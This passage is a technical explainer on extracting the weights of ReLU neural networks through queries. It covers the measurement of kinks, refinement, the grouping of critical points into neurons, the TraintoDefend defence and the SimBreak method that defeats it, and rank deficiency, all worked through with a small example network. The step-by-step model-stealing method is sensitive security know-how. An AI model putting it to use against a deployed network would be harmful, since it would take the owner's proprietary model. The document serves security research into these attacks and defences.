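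Liu and colleagues write the system with as many directions as there are neurons in the previous layer. This is always enough to get all the information available from one critical point, regardless of how many inputs the network has. For a network with 784 inputs and eight neurons in the previous layer, eight directions are enough.

Measuring the kinks takes two queries for each of the s directions, two for each of the s − 1 sums with the reference direction, and one at x*, for a total of 4s − 1. With eight neurons in the previous layer, this is at most 31 queries. Locating the critical point takes additional queries.

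### Neuron 4 at the point (4, 0)

At (4, 0), where neurons 1 and 2 are active, the rows of Γ are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). The attacker probes along (1, 2), (2, 1) and then their sum. The last column of the table contains the second difference divided by ε.

| Direction Δ | Hidden step ΓΔ | Kink |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, −1, 0) | 10 |
| (2, 1) | (3, 1, 0) | 2 |
| (3, 3) | (6, 0, 0) | 12 |

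With ε = 0.1, for example, the output is 3 at (4, 0), 4 at (4.1, 0.2) and 3 at (3.9, −0.2). The second difference is 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, which is 0.1 times 10.

The kink along the sum is 12 = 10 + 2, so the two measurements have the same sign. The equations are

3w₁ − w₂ = 10,
3w₁ + w₂ = 2.

Adding them gives 6w₁ = 12, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −4. Neuron 4 has an output weight of 1, so c = 1 and these are the true weights. An attacker who does not know c divides both right-hand sides by the reference kink of 10 and gets (0.2, −0.4), which has the same ratio.

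Without the sign test, the attacker could have wrongly assumed opposite signs, making the second equation 3w₁ + w₂ = −2. The solution would then have been (4/3, −6), with a ratio of −4.5 instead of −2.

Because neuron 3 is inactive at (4, 0), the third entry of every hidden step is zero, so any value of w₃, the weight on neuron 3, satisfies the equations. The attacker has a partial signature and must find the missing entry at another critical point of neuron 4 where neuron 3 is active. This requires deciding that the two points belong to the same neuron.

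Finding the bias takes no further queries, because the neuron's value at a critical point is zero. The first-layer outputs at (4, 0) are 5, 2 and 0, so 2·5 − 4·2 + b = 0 and b = −2. With the weights (0.2, −0.4), the same calculation gives −0.2, so the bias is scaled by the same factor as the weights. The missing weight does not affect the calculation, since it multiplies an output of zero.

### How the system looked in 2020

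Carlini and colleagues wrote the equations slightly differently. They drew the directions Δₘ from a normal distribution, using one more direction than the layer has neurons, and defined yₘ as a second derivative taken along Δₘ and the first direction. They then solved hₘ·w = yₘ for w, where the hidden vector hₘ is the previous layer's outputs at x* + Δₘ. Canales-Martínez and colleagues repeated this form in their summary of the attack.

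Taken literally, the formula contains an extra constant, −b. The hidden vector after the step is the hidden vector at x* plus the hidden step, and the part at x* contributes −b because the neuron's value there is zero. In the example, a step of 0.1 times (1, 2) gives the hidden vector (5.3, 1.9, 0). Multiplying by the weights gives 2·5.3 − 4·1.9 = 3, of which the step contributes 1 and −b contributes 2. Liu and colleagues remove the constant by writing the equations with ΓΔ, so that only changes appear in them.

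### Rounding errors grow from layer to layer

With exact arithmetic, the attacker could stop here. In practice, small rounding errors in the outputs become much larger relative errors in the kink.

The outputs near (4, 0) are close to 3, where neighboring 64-bit numbers are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. With a step of ε = 10⁻⁸, the second difference along (2, 1) is 2 × 10⁻⁸, and an error of one such gap changes it by about one part in 45 million. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so at this step size the outputs round to the same number and the kink can't be detected.

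Carlini and colleagues recovered first-layer weights to about 20 bits by this method, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶. The attacker uses these weights to calculate Γ for the second layer, so both the coefficients and the right-hand sides of the equations are slightly wrong. The error in the second layer grew to about 10⁻⁴. They report that an error this large can make recovery of the third layer fail completely, because the hidden values the attacker calculates no longer match the real ones closely enough.

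### Refining a neuron from several critical points

To stop the growth, Carlini and colleagues improve each layer's weights before moving on to the next. They use a second system of equations, based on the positions of critical points rather than the sizes of kinks.

Suppose the attacker knows several critical points of one neuron. Let h be the vector of outputs from the previous layer at one of these points. The neuron's value is zero there, so

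w·h + b = 0.

Each further critical point gives another equation for the same weights and bias. If the previous layer has d neurons, there are d + 1 unknowns, but their overall scale is arbitrary, so d independent equations are enough.

Three critical points determine neuron 4 completely:

| Critical point | First-layer outputs h | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | w₁ + b = 0 |
| (4, 0) | (5, 2, 0) | 5w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0 |
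| (10, 3) | (14, 5, 6) | 14w₁ + 5w₂ + 6w₃ + b = 0 |

Setting w₁ = 1 gives b = −1, then w₂ = −2 and w₃ = −0.5. All four numbers are half the true ones. The weight on neuron 3 could not be recovered at (4, 0), but it can be at (10, 3) because neuron 3 is active there.

This system cannot replace the one with random directions, because the attacker must already know that the points belong to the same neuron. Carlini and colleagues therefore start from rough weights for the neuron and use them to calculate where its critical points should be, which takes no queries. Because the weights are rough, these points lie slightly off the true boundary. From each one, the attacker searches along a short random segment for the nearby true critical point, calculates the hidden vector there, and solves the new system.

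The search sometimes finds the boundary of a different neuron because it is closer. A few of these outliers can ruin the solution from ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Shortening the segments reduces the number of wrong boundaries faster than the number of right ones. Carlini and colleagues used segments so short that about half the searches found nothing, and solved the equations with a method that tolerates outliers. When this still failed to produce a valid improvement, they kept the old weights.

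Refinement reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ (3 × 10⁻⁵) to 2⁻³⁵ (3 × 10⁻¹¹) or better. It assumes that the earlier layers' weights are already precise, because errors in them make the hidden vectors wrong, and more accurate critical points cannot correct that.

### Is refinement worth its cost?

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, timed the different parts of the attack. In the second layers of ten small networks trained on random data, refinement took between 26% and 82% of the signature recovery time. In networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, refinement took up to 33 times as long as the rest of signature recovery.

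They concluded that an attacker can skip refinement before recovering the next layer if 32-bit precision is enough for the weights. An attacker who needs 64-bit precision can refine the weights while recovering the next layer. They also found that sign recovery works equally well in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

This advice conflicts with the experience of Carlini and colleagues, who found that errors in the second layer could make recovery of the third fail. Liu and colleagues also consider refinement crucial, because errors accumulate and eventually prevent the recovery of deeper layers. They say the earlier experiments on deep networks attacked single layers and assumed that all previous layers had been recovered perfectly. Such experiments cannot show how errors build up from layer to layer, so skipping refinement is best supported for shallow networks.

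Liu and colleagues collect far more critical points at the start than the original attack did, mainly to filter out false solutions. Once they have grouped the points by neuron, they reuse them for refinement instead of running a separate search, so refinement takes only a small part of the total time.

It is unclear how many bits of precision a very deep network would require. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found 64-bit arithmetic sufficient for a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but they recovered only the signs and took the signatures as given. They expect that considerably deeper networks may need higher precision, with the number of bits growing at most polynomially with network size. Liu and colleagues still name floating-point error as the main obstacle to extending their complete attacks to deeper networks.

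### Scaling the columns

The attacker performs refinement at the end of each layer, after using less precise numbers to solve the equations for the partial signatures. Liu and colleagues found that part of the error at this earlier stage comes from the arbitrary scale of the recovered neurons.

The attacker knows each neuron of the previous layer only up to a factor, and these factors can differ widely. In the second layer of one MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, they ranged from 0.56 to 161.71, excluding one neuron with a factor of zero. Each factor multiplies one column of the system, so some columns contained numbers hundreds of times larger than others. A system with such uneven columns can be ill-conditioned, meaning small errors in the coefficients cause large errors in the solution.

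The remedy is to rescale each column so that its entries lie between −1 and 1, solve the system, and then multiply the scaling factors back into the solution. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but it improved the floating-point result for one third-layer neuron in the same network. Without scaling, the ratios of two of its weights to its first weight came out as −1.13 and −0.54 instead of −1.08 and −0.56. With scaling, the ratios for all six visible weights were correct to two decimal places.

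Scaling made the partial signatures across the third layer of such a network about ten times more precise. The share of critical points that the attack could merge with others of the same neuron rose from 88.9% to 96.2%, nearly all the points that belonged to the layer. This also saves time, because the attacker has to collect extra points to make up for those that fail to merge, and the time needed to compare points grows polynomially with their number.

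### Avoiding flat kinks

Refinement depends on the exact positions of the critical points, which the attacker calculates by intersecting two straight pieces of the output. If their slopes are nearly equal, a tiny error in either piece moves the calculated intersection a long way.

The formula for the corner divides by the difference between the slopes. At (4, 0), the slope of the example network's output changes by 10 along (1, 2) and by 2 along (2, 1). The same small error in an output therefore shifts the calculated corner five times as far along (2, 1) as along (1, 2).

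Liu and colleagues classify critical points by the angle between the two pieces and refine using only the points where the slope changes a lot. This made little difference in networks with eight neurons per layer, where few points were flat. They report a clearer benefit in wider networks, and a threefold gain in precision in the first layer of one network they attacked.

### Using all the outputs at once

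Abad and colleagues, who combine all of a network's outputs to estimate first-layer weights, also worked out how this would apply to deeper layers.

They compare the network's Jacobians on the two sides of a boundary. A Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output along every input axis. If only one neuron changes state between the two sides, the difference between the Jacobians has the form

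c · (Γᵀa)ᵀ,

where c is now a column vector with one entry for each output. The vector Γᵀa is the normal of the neuron's boundary. Every row of the matrix is a multiple of this normal, so the matrix has rank one.

At (4, 0), the slopes of the example network are (−2, 6) on one side of the boundary and (0, 0) on the other. If the network had a second output with a weight of 3 on neuron 4 and the same weight as before on neuron 5, the difference between the Jacobians would have the rows (−2, 6) and (−6, 18), which point in the same direction. The equation Γᵀw = (−2, 6) then becomes w₁ + w₂ = −2 and w₁ − w₂ = 6, which again gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −4.

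The attacker does not need a sign test, because this method measures the slopes on each side separately instead of adding the outputs from both sides, but it requires measuring along every input axis. With 784 inputs, the two Jacobians take 1,570 queries, while random directions would need only 31 if the previous layer had eight neurons.

Rounding errors make the rows of the measured matrix point in slightly different directions. Abad and colleagues find the best common direction with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. The largest is the closest rank-one matrix to the measured one. Its row direction, called the leading right singular vector, is the estimate of the normal. Outputs with larger kinks have more influence on this estimate. The decomposition also helps detect whether two neurons changed state between the measurements,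 because the matrix then normally has more than one large singular value.

The column vector c is also informative: for a neuron in the last hidden layer, it is a multiple of that neuron's weights into the outputs, so it has the same direction at every critical point of the neuron. An attack might therefore work from the output end of the network as well as the input end. But Abad and colleagues found that the columns do not generally determine the biases or the signs, and that there is no reliable way to tell which layer a column comes from. They left the two-sided attack as an open problem.

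### Results at lower precision

The experiments covered networks with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, so the version for deeper layers remains untested. The table shows median results for networks trained on MNIST. The error is the largest error in any weight or bias, after scaling each neuron's weight vector to length one.

| Method | Queries at 64 bits | Error at 64 bits | Error at 32 bits | Error at 16 bits |
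|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, as in Carlini and colleagues | 6,268 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0041 | 0.22 |
| All outputs, short steps | 1,570 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00082 | 0.22 |
| All outputs, long steps | 55,445 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.049 | 0.25 |
| All outputs, long steps and correction | 201,510 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.039 | 0.30 |

With short steps, using all the outputs brought no gain at 64 bits, but at 32 bits it cut the error to a fifth with a quarter of the queries. To isolate the effect of the decomposition, Abad and colleagues also read the weights from a single row of the same matrix. At 32 bits, this made the error in direction about 18 times as large for trained networks and 13 times as large for random ones.

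The attacker takes long steps because they reduce the error in the measured slopes. If each output has an error of at most η, the slope has an error of at most 2η divided by the length of the interval over which it is measured. The attacker therefore doubles the interval until a test suggests that it extends beyond the linear region. To correct the estimated normal, the attacker then measures the kink along directions perpendicular to it. A perfect estimate would give no kink in those directions, so the attacker uses any remaining kink to adjust the estimate.

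At 64 bits, the long steps reduced the error by a factor of more than 10,000. Abad and colleagues attribute the accompanying improvement in the bias to using all outputs. But short steps with all outputs and long steps with one output both left the error near 10⁻¹⁰, so the improvement seems to require both long steps and all outputs.

At 32 bits the long steps made the results worse, because rounding errors made the test miss boundaries. Abad and colleagues checked the accepted intervals against the true weights. None of 14,400 intervals crossed a boundary at 64 bits, but at 32 bits 44% did in trained networks and 55% did in random ones.

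At 16 bits, no method recovered the trained networks. The median angle between the estimated and true weights was about 48 degrees with one output and 52 degrees with all outputs and short steps. In the random networks, it fell from about 42 degrees with one output to 18 degrees with all outputs and short steps, and to 7 degrees with long steps and correction. These figures include only the crossings where the attacker could take a measurement, which were 2.4% of attempts in random networks and 1.1% in trained ones, compared with at least 97% at 32 bits.

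## Deciding whether two critical points belong to the same neuron

At (4, 0), the attacker found only two of neuron 4's three weights, so the third has to come from another of that neuron's critical points. However, the search does not identify which neuron each critical point belongs to. The attacker has to compare the points' partial signatures to group them by neuron, and then combine the weights found in each group.

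### Merging two partial signatures

The point (−10/3, 4) lies on the vertical piece of neuron 4's boundary. Neurons 1 and 3 are active there and neuron 2 is not, so the rows of Γ are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0.5, 2). The attacker probes along (1, 2) and (2, 1), as at (4, 0), and finds kinks of 1.5 and 3 with the same sign. Dividing by the first kink gives the equations

3w₁ + 4.5w₃ = 1,
3w₁ + 3w₃ = 2,

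with the solution w₁ = 4/3 and w₃ = −2/3. The attacker now has two partial signatures:

| Critical point | Partial signature as measured | In the scale of the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (0.2, −0.4, ?) | (2, −4, ?) |
| (−10/3, 4) | (4/3, ?, −2/3) | (2, ?, −1) |

The two partial signatures share only the weight on neuron 1. Multiplying the first by 20/3 gives (4/3, −8/3, ?), which matches the second in that entry. The second supplies the missing entry, so the merged signature is (4/3, −8/3, −2/3), or (1, −2, −1/2) after division by 4/3. This is half the true weights (2, −4, −1).

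Carlini and colleagues state the general rule that two critical points belong to the same neuron only if one partial signature is a constant multiple of the other on all the entries they share. The constant may be negative, since the sign of each signature is still unknown.

Liu and colleagues call a merged signature a component, and the number of critical points merged into it the component's size. A component can contain the weights on neurons that are never all active in the same region. Points from deeper layers can also merge, but the original attack assigned every component of more than two points to the target layer and stopped when it had as many of these components as the layer has neurons.

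### How many shared entries are enough

If two partial signatures share only one known entry, we can merge them by rescaling one to match the other, but we can't check whether they belong to the same neuron. For example, the point (2, 32/7) belongs to neuron 5 and has the partial signature (−3, ?, 5). Multiplied by −2/3, this becomes (2, ?, −10/3), which fits (2, −4, ?) as well as the correct partner did. The merged row would be (2, −4, −10/3), but no neuron in the network has these weights.

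When two partial signatures share two entries, the first fixes the scaling factor and the second tests the match. At (7, −1), another critical point of neuron 5, neurons 1 and 2 are active and the partial signature is (−3, 4, ?). The factor −2/3 again matches the first entry to that of (2, −4, ?), but it turns the second into −8/3 instead of −4, so the attacker rejects the merge. Each further shared entry adds another check. If the weights of different neurons are unrelated and the attacker requires agreement to about 10⁻⁵, a wrong pair passes one check with a probability of very roughly 10⁻⁵, and two checks with a probability of very roughly 10⁻¹⁰.

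Carlini and colleagues express this as a uniqueness condition on the weight matrix: no two rows may be proportional on more than γ entries. Two partial signatures that agree on more than γ shared entries must then come from the same row. In the example network, the rows (2, −4, −1) and (−3, 4, 5) are not proportional on any two entries, so the condition holds with γ = 1 and two shared entries are enough. The original paper requires an overlap of at least γ, but an overlap of exactly γ is too small because, with γ = 1, it would allow the false merge with (2, 32/7).

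The size of the overlap depends on the width of the previous layer. If each of its neurons is active at half the critical points, independently of the others, two points share a quarter of the entries on average. That is 64 entries for a layer of 256 neurons but only two for a layer of eight, which leaves a single check. The example network has two inputs, so one critical point can determine at most two weights, and partial signatures with different missing entries share at most one entry, which leaves no check.

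The attacker can also check the bias, which can be calculated from any partial signature. When the weight on neuron 1 is scaled to 2, the bias is −2 at both (4, 0) and (−10/3, 4) but 2 at (2, 32/7), so the false merge fails this check.

### Following a boundary from one point to the next

The attacker can also start from one critical point and follow the neuron's boundary to find more points that belong to the same neuron. In the example, the attacker follows the boundary from (4, 0) through the bends at (1, −1) and (−10/3, 10/3) to (−10/3, 4).

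Carlini and colleagues start by choosing a direction along the flat piece and using the recovered layers to calculate how far the piece extends in that direction before a known neuron switches. A slightly wrong direction would lead away from the boundary, so they first go part of the way, search for the boundary nearby and correct the direction.

Where two boundaries meet, the algorithm searches for critical points along the sides of a small square around the intersection. The two boundaries cross the square's sides four times in total. The algorithm keeps doubling the square until another crossing appears, which means another neuron's boundary has entered it. It then goes back to the largest square with only four crossings, takes a point there on the boundary it is following, and continues from that point.

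When a network has many inputs, a flat piece extends in many directions, and a search along a random one may take a long time to reach a region that reveals a missing weight. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare 1,000 random directions and choose the one that comes closest to switching a neuron they have so far seen in only one state.

Attackers use this targeted search mainly to complete components that lack entries after the random search. They still compare signatures to make the first grouping.

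### Grouping many noisy signatures

Because of measurement errors, two partial signatures of the same neuron are only approximately proportional. Carlini and colleagues initially divided each signature by its first entry to make them comparable. This works badly if the first entry is tiny, because its large relative error spreads to all the other entries.

The practical algorithm treats the partial signatures as nodes of a graph. It draws an edge between two nodes if enough of their entries agree to within a tolerance, for which 10⁻⁵ worked well. The required number of agreeing entries is the logarithm of the number of inputs. Each connected component, meaning a set of nodes linked directly or through others, becomes one candidate neuron. Two partial signatures with no shared entries can therefore be in the same group if a third is linked to both.

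Within a group, the algorithm estimates the scale factor between two signatures as the median of the ratios of their entries, so a few bad entries have little influence. It uses the standard deviation of the ratios as an error estimate. If two signatures can be compared more accurately through a third, the algorithm multiplies the two intermediate factors. It then expresses the neuron's weights relative to the reference with the smallest total error, which avoids dividing by a poorly measured weight.

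Wu and colleagues describe a slightly different threshold in the attack they tested, which requires max{4, 2(log d − 2)} agreeing entries for signatures of length d. This count includes the entry used for scaling, which always agrees, so four agreements amount to three checks. If neurons are independent and each is active half the time, only about 11% of pairs share four or more entries when the previous layer has eight neurons. For the first layer of a network with 784 inputs, ten agreements are enough, and the other 774 entries may differ by any amount.

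Grouping by connected components is also fragile, because a single wrong edge merges two neurons' groups even if every other pair of signatures across the groups is clearly inconsistent.

Comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of points. The 3,000 critical points that Liu and colleagues used for the fourth layer of one network make about 4.5 million pairs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), which attacks networks that return only a class label, excludes this comparison from the running time of its proof of concept.

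### How many critical points are needed

The number of points needed is an instance of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. Suppose the network has N hidden neurons and each new critical point is equally likely to belong to any of them. If k neurons are still missing, the next point belongs to one of these with probability k/N, so the attacker needs N/k more points on average to find one. Adding up the waiting times gives

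N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N),

which is roughly N log N. For a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, this is about 304 points.

The attacker needs several critical points per neuron to form a component and reveal all the weights. If the previous layer has eight neurons, each active half the time, an average of one weight is still missing after three points. After six points, the average falls to one eighth.

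The assumption of equal shares is reasonable for the first layer, because every long enough line crosses all of that layer's boundaries, but it fails in deeper layers. If a neuron accounts for only one in 10,000 critical points, the search must collect about 30,000 points to find three from that neuron. Meanwhile, it keeps finding more points from the common neurons, and each extra point adds to the number of comparisons.

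Liu and colleagues encountered such neurons in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. They limited themselves to a million critical points, an average of about 488 per neuron, because some neurons would have needed too many queries to reach 200. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* also reports trained neurons that are almost dead, meaning they rarely activate.

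Some neurons never switch in the region the attacker searches, or switch there without affecting the output, so no number of points from that region will reveal them. In the example network, neurons 1 and 4 both switch in the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, but the only crease there comes from neuron 4.

### A defence that makes neurons alike

The uniqueness condition suggests a defence: train the network so that its neurons have similar weights. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, developed this idea at North Carolina State University. Their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

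loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum of squared differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer).

A larger λ makes the neurons more alike but may reduce accuracy. The defender can limit the penalty to the first layer or to some pairs of neurons within it. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough, because the attacker needs that layer's weights to recover those of later layers. The defence adds no computation at inference.

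They tested it on six networks trained on random data and seven trained on MNIST. On MNIST, accuracy changed by between -0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. The existing attack took between 14 minutes and four hours on the unprotected networks and did not succeed on the protected ones within the 48-hour limit. The parameter counts listed with these times match the first hidden layer alone, so the times are probably not for extracting whole networks.

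Kurian and Aysu explain the protection by saying that similar neurons switch together. If two neurons with weights a and b and output weights c₁ and c₂ switch at the same point, the attacker measures a mixture, and the ratio of the first two weights comes out as

(c₁a₂ + c₂b₂) / (c₁a₁ + c₂b₁).

They call this signature incorrect. But if the neurons have identical weights, b equals a and the ratio reduces to a₂/a₁, which is correct. If their biases are also identical, the attacker can replace both neurons with one whose output weight is c₁ + c₂ without changing the network's function.

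If the neurons are merely similar, their boundaries are in different places, so a short enough step crosses only one of them. Wu and colleagues probed around critical points of protected networks and confirmed this for steps of about 0.00003 or less.

Kurian and Aysu also calculated a probability of a successful attack as the share of the input space that lies between the boundaries of the two least similar neurons, where one neuron is active and the other is not. They reason that an attacker can separate the neurons with a random input only if that input falls in this gap. For one network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, the probability fell from 0.74 to 0.0017.

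However, the attacker searches along lines, so it does not need to hit the gap by chance. Suppose two neurons have no biases, their weights are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and both inputs range from −1 to 1. Only 2.3% of the input square lies between their boundaries. Yet the vertical line x = 1 crosses one boundary at y = −1 and the other at about y = −0.91. These crossings are about 0.09 apart, which is thousands of times longer than a typical probing step, so the attacker sees two separate corners. The calculated probability is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed.

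Kurian and Aysu's description of the failed attacks suggests that they failed at the grouping step. The attack found fewer groups than the layer had neurons, collected more critical points and grouped them again, but never reached the expected number. Kurian and Aysu acknowledged that the defence does not improve theoretical security and that the attack still takes polynomial time. In the university's announcement of the defence (*Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, AlphaGalileo), Aysu expected people to eventually find ways around security measures.

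### Breaking the defence by comparing all the weights

Wu and colleagues published such a method in November 2026. They first examined the groups the original attack formed. In four ordinary networks with two hidden layers, the attack drew no wrong edges between first-layer neurons. In the protected versions, it drew between 83 and 50,074 wrong edges, and every first-layer neuron ended up in a wrong group.

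The penalty had made enough individual weights nearly equal to satisfy the rule of ten agreeing entries, though the full rows still differed. It worked on some networks where λ was only 10⁻⁹, possibly because many pixels near the edges of MNIST images are always black. The ordinary loss does not constrain the weights on those pixels, so even a weak penalty may pull them together.

Their replacement rule, SimBreak, compares all the shared entries at once. Let p and q be two partial signatures restricted to these entries. SimBreak calculates the factor that brings q as close as possible to p in the least-squares sense,

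s = (p·q) / (q·q),

and measures the remaining difference as |p − sq| / |p|. This equals the sine of the angle between the two vectors. It is zero if they are proportional, even with a negative factor.

For (2, −4) from neuron 4 and (−3, 4) from neuron 5, the factor is −22/25 and the remaining difference is about 0.18. For two critical points of neuron 4 with the same active neurons, the remaining difference would be zero, apart from measurement errors.

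SimBreak then scales the second bias, b′, by the same factor s and compares it with the first, b, by calculating |b − sb′| / (|b| + |sb′|). This difference is zero if the biases agree after scaling and one if they have opposite signs. It separates neurons whose boundaries are parallel but in different places. SimBreak draws an edge only if both differences are below their thresholds. Wu and colleagues do not state the thresholds they used.

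In tests on six protected MNIST networks that Kurian and Aysu had released, the original rule recovered none of the first-layer signatures, and SimBreak recovered all of them.

| Hidden layers | Wrong edges with the original rule | Critical points used with SimBreak | Largest relative error with SimBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 neurons | 83 | 27 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 of 16 neurons | 337 | 52 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
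| 2 of 32 neurons | 12,338 | 97 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 of 64 neurons | 50,074 | 200 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 of 16 neurons | not reported | 50 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 of 16 neurons | not reported | 56 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

SimBreak needed only three to four critical points per first-layer neuron. Queries to the protected networks had already provided the necessary information, and the 48-hour failures came from how the attack processed it.

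### Where similar neurons could still be a problem

TraintoDefend broke the uniqueness condition only for the small overlap that the original attack accepted. A rule that requires ten agreeing entries works if no two rows share ten or more entries, up to a factor, but the penalty in TraintoDefend produced rows that do. However, every critical point of a first-layer neuron reveals all 784 weights, so the attacker can require all of them to agree. The condition then fails only for rows that are proportional as a whole, and the bias distinguishes most of these.

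If two neurons have the same weights and bias, the attacker can use one recovered signature for both. Wu and colleagues add that if the grouping is still ambiguous, the attacker can try several groupings, recover the rest of the network for each, and compare the results with the original.

Their experiments covered the first layer's signatures, but not its signs or the later layers. Similar neurons may make the signs harder to recover. Foerster and colleagues studied a method that determines a neuron's sign by changing the input in a way that mainly affects that neuron. The method gave the wrong sign with high confidence when they moved two difficult neurons closer to their neighbors, and the right sign when they moved the two further away. This finding partly inspired TraintoDefend.

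Another method, for layers with fewer neurons than inputs, finds all the signs together by solving a system of linear equations. It does not need to isolate a neuron, so it may work on these protected networks, although nearly equal rows would make the equations more sensitive to rounding errors.

In deeper layers, the attacker cannot always demand a larger overlap, because inactive neurons hide some of the weights. If two points share only two or three entries, even a rule that uses all of them has only one or two checks, plus the bias. Similar weights on those few entries could cause false merges that SimBreak cannot detect. Kurian and Aysu suggest that their defence could extend to later layers, but their recommended setting protects only the first layer, which is also the only one Wu and colleagues tested.

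False merges occur in deeper layers even without a defence. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, attacked trained networks that return only class labels. They found that some combinations of active neurons in deeper layers can occur much more often than others. Observations from different neurons can then pass the consistency check and produce signatures that belong to no neuron.

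## When the equations do not determine the weights

A single critical point can produce a false signature before the attacker merges anything. At (4, 0) there were two unknown weights and two independent equations. The point (8, 1.75) also lies on the boundary of neuron 4, but all three first-layer neurons are active there, with outputs of 10.75, 4.25 and 2.5. The attacker now has three unknown weights but still only two independent equations, because the input has two dimensions. This is a case of rank deficiency, which means that the rank of Γ is smaller than the number of active neurons in the previous layer.

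### A wrong answer that satisfies every equation

The rows of Γ at (8, 1.75) are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0.5, 2). The attacker probes along the two axes and then along their sum.

| Direction Δ | Hidden step ΓΔ | Kink |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1, 2) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0, 2.5) | 1.5 |

The last kink is the difference between the other two, so their signs are opposite. In the scale of the true weights, the equations are

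w₁ + w₂ + 0.5w₃ = −2.5,
w₁ − w₂ + 2w₃ = 4.

The direction (1, 1) gives a third equation, 2w₁ + 2.5w₃ = 1.5, which is the sum of the first two. Any direction (p, q) gives p times the first equation plus q times the second, so more random directions at the same point add no information.

The solutions are all the vectors of the form

(2, −4, −1) + t(−5, 3, 4),

where t can be any number. The vector (−5, 3, 4) has a dot product of zero with every hidden step the attacker can produce here, so adding a multiple of it changes no kink. Such vectors make up the kernel of Γᵀ, the set of vectors that this matrix turns into zero.

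Standard least-squares solvers return the shortest of these solutions, (−0.6, −2.44, 1.08), at t = 0.52. This vector is not a multiple of the true row, but it satisfies both equations exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the fit error. Setting the neuron's value at (8, 1.75) to zero then gives a bias of 14.12 instead of −2.

The false neuron has the same value as neuron 4 wherever all three first-layer neurons are active, but it can differ where any of them is inactive. At (4, 0), for example, its value is 5·(−0.6) + 2·(−2.44) + 14.12 = 6.24 instead of 0.

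A second critical point from the same region does not help detect the error. At (10, 3) the same three neurons are active, and the solver returns the same weights and bias. The partial signatures from the two points agree on three shared entries and on the bias, so they pass the usual tests for merging and form a component that matches no neuron in the network. The wrong signature does not merge with the correct partial signature from (4, 0), because the ratios of their first two entries differ. Rank deficiency can therefore create false components and keep true ones from growing.

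Abad and colleagues treat this problem separately from partial signatures and consider it more severe. An inactive neuron leaves a gap in a known position, whereas solving a rank-deficient system gives a plausible number for every active neuron. The attacker can still identify the affected points by calculating the rank of Γ, which takes no queries. The original attack by Carlini and colleagues handles the gaps but not rank deficiency.

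### Narrow passages in earlier layers

Most networks in these experiments have hundreds of inputs, so the shortage usually arises inside the network. If only two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second, the attacker can vary only two of the numbers entering the second layer. The second layer's three active outputs can then move in only two independent directions, which is too few to determine a third-layer neuron's weights on them.

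For any number of layers, Γᵢ₋₁ is a product that includes the diagonal matrices I₁ to Iᵢ₋₁. The rank of a product cannot exceed that of any factor, and the rank of Iₖ is the number of active neurons in layer k. The layer with the fewest active neurons therefore limits the number of independent equations. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that the rank typically equals this smallest number but can be lower. This happens, for example, if two active first-layer neurons have proportional weights.

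Liu and colleagues use a probability argument to explain why depth makes the problem worse. Let s be the number of active neurons in layer i − 1, just before the target layer, and let X be the number of active neurons in a random layer. They give the probability of rank deficiency as

1 − P(X ≥ s)ⁱ⁻¹.

The formula assumes that the numbers of active neurons in the layers are independent and identically distributed, and that the rank equals the smallest of these numbers. For a fixed s with P(X ≥ s) below 1, the probability of rank deficiency approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The exponent should probably be i − 2, because layer i − 1 has s active neurons by definition and only the layers before it can have fewer, but this does not change the trend.

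How often the system has a unique solution depends on the architecture. Suppose every neuron is active half the time, independently of the others, and every hidden layer has eight neurons. With the corrected exponent, and averaging over s, the system has a unique solution at about 60% of critical points in the third layer, 44% in the fourth and 23% in the eighth. In the deepest network that Carlini and colleagues attacked, the first hidden layer was twice as wide as the second. Under the same assumptions about neuron activity, about 98% of its third-layer critical points would give a unique solution, so they would rarely have encountered the problem in their experiments.

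Liu and colleagues measured a much worse shortage than this simple model predicts. In a network trained on MNIST with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4 gave a uniquely solvable system, and the share was even lower in deeper layers. A likely reason is that the typical number of active neurons varies between layers in a trained network. If an early layer usually has few active neurons and a later one has many, nearly every critical point in the layers after them is rank-deficient.

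The rank typically settles after the first few layers, but at a different value from the number of unknown weights. With 256 neurons per layer and the same independence assumptions, an attacker on the eighth layer would face about 128 unknown weights with a rank of about 117. Most points would be rank-deficient, but each would lack only a small share of the equations it needs.

### A comparison with Leaky ReLU

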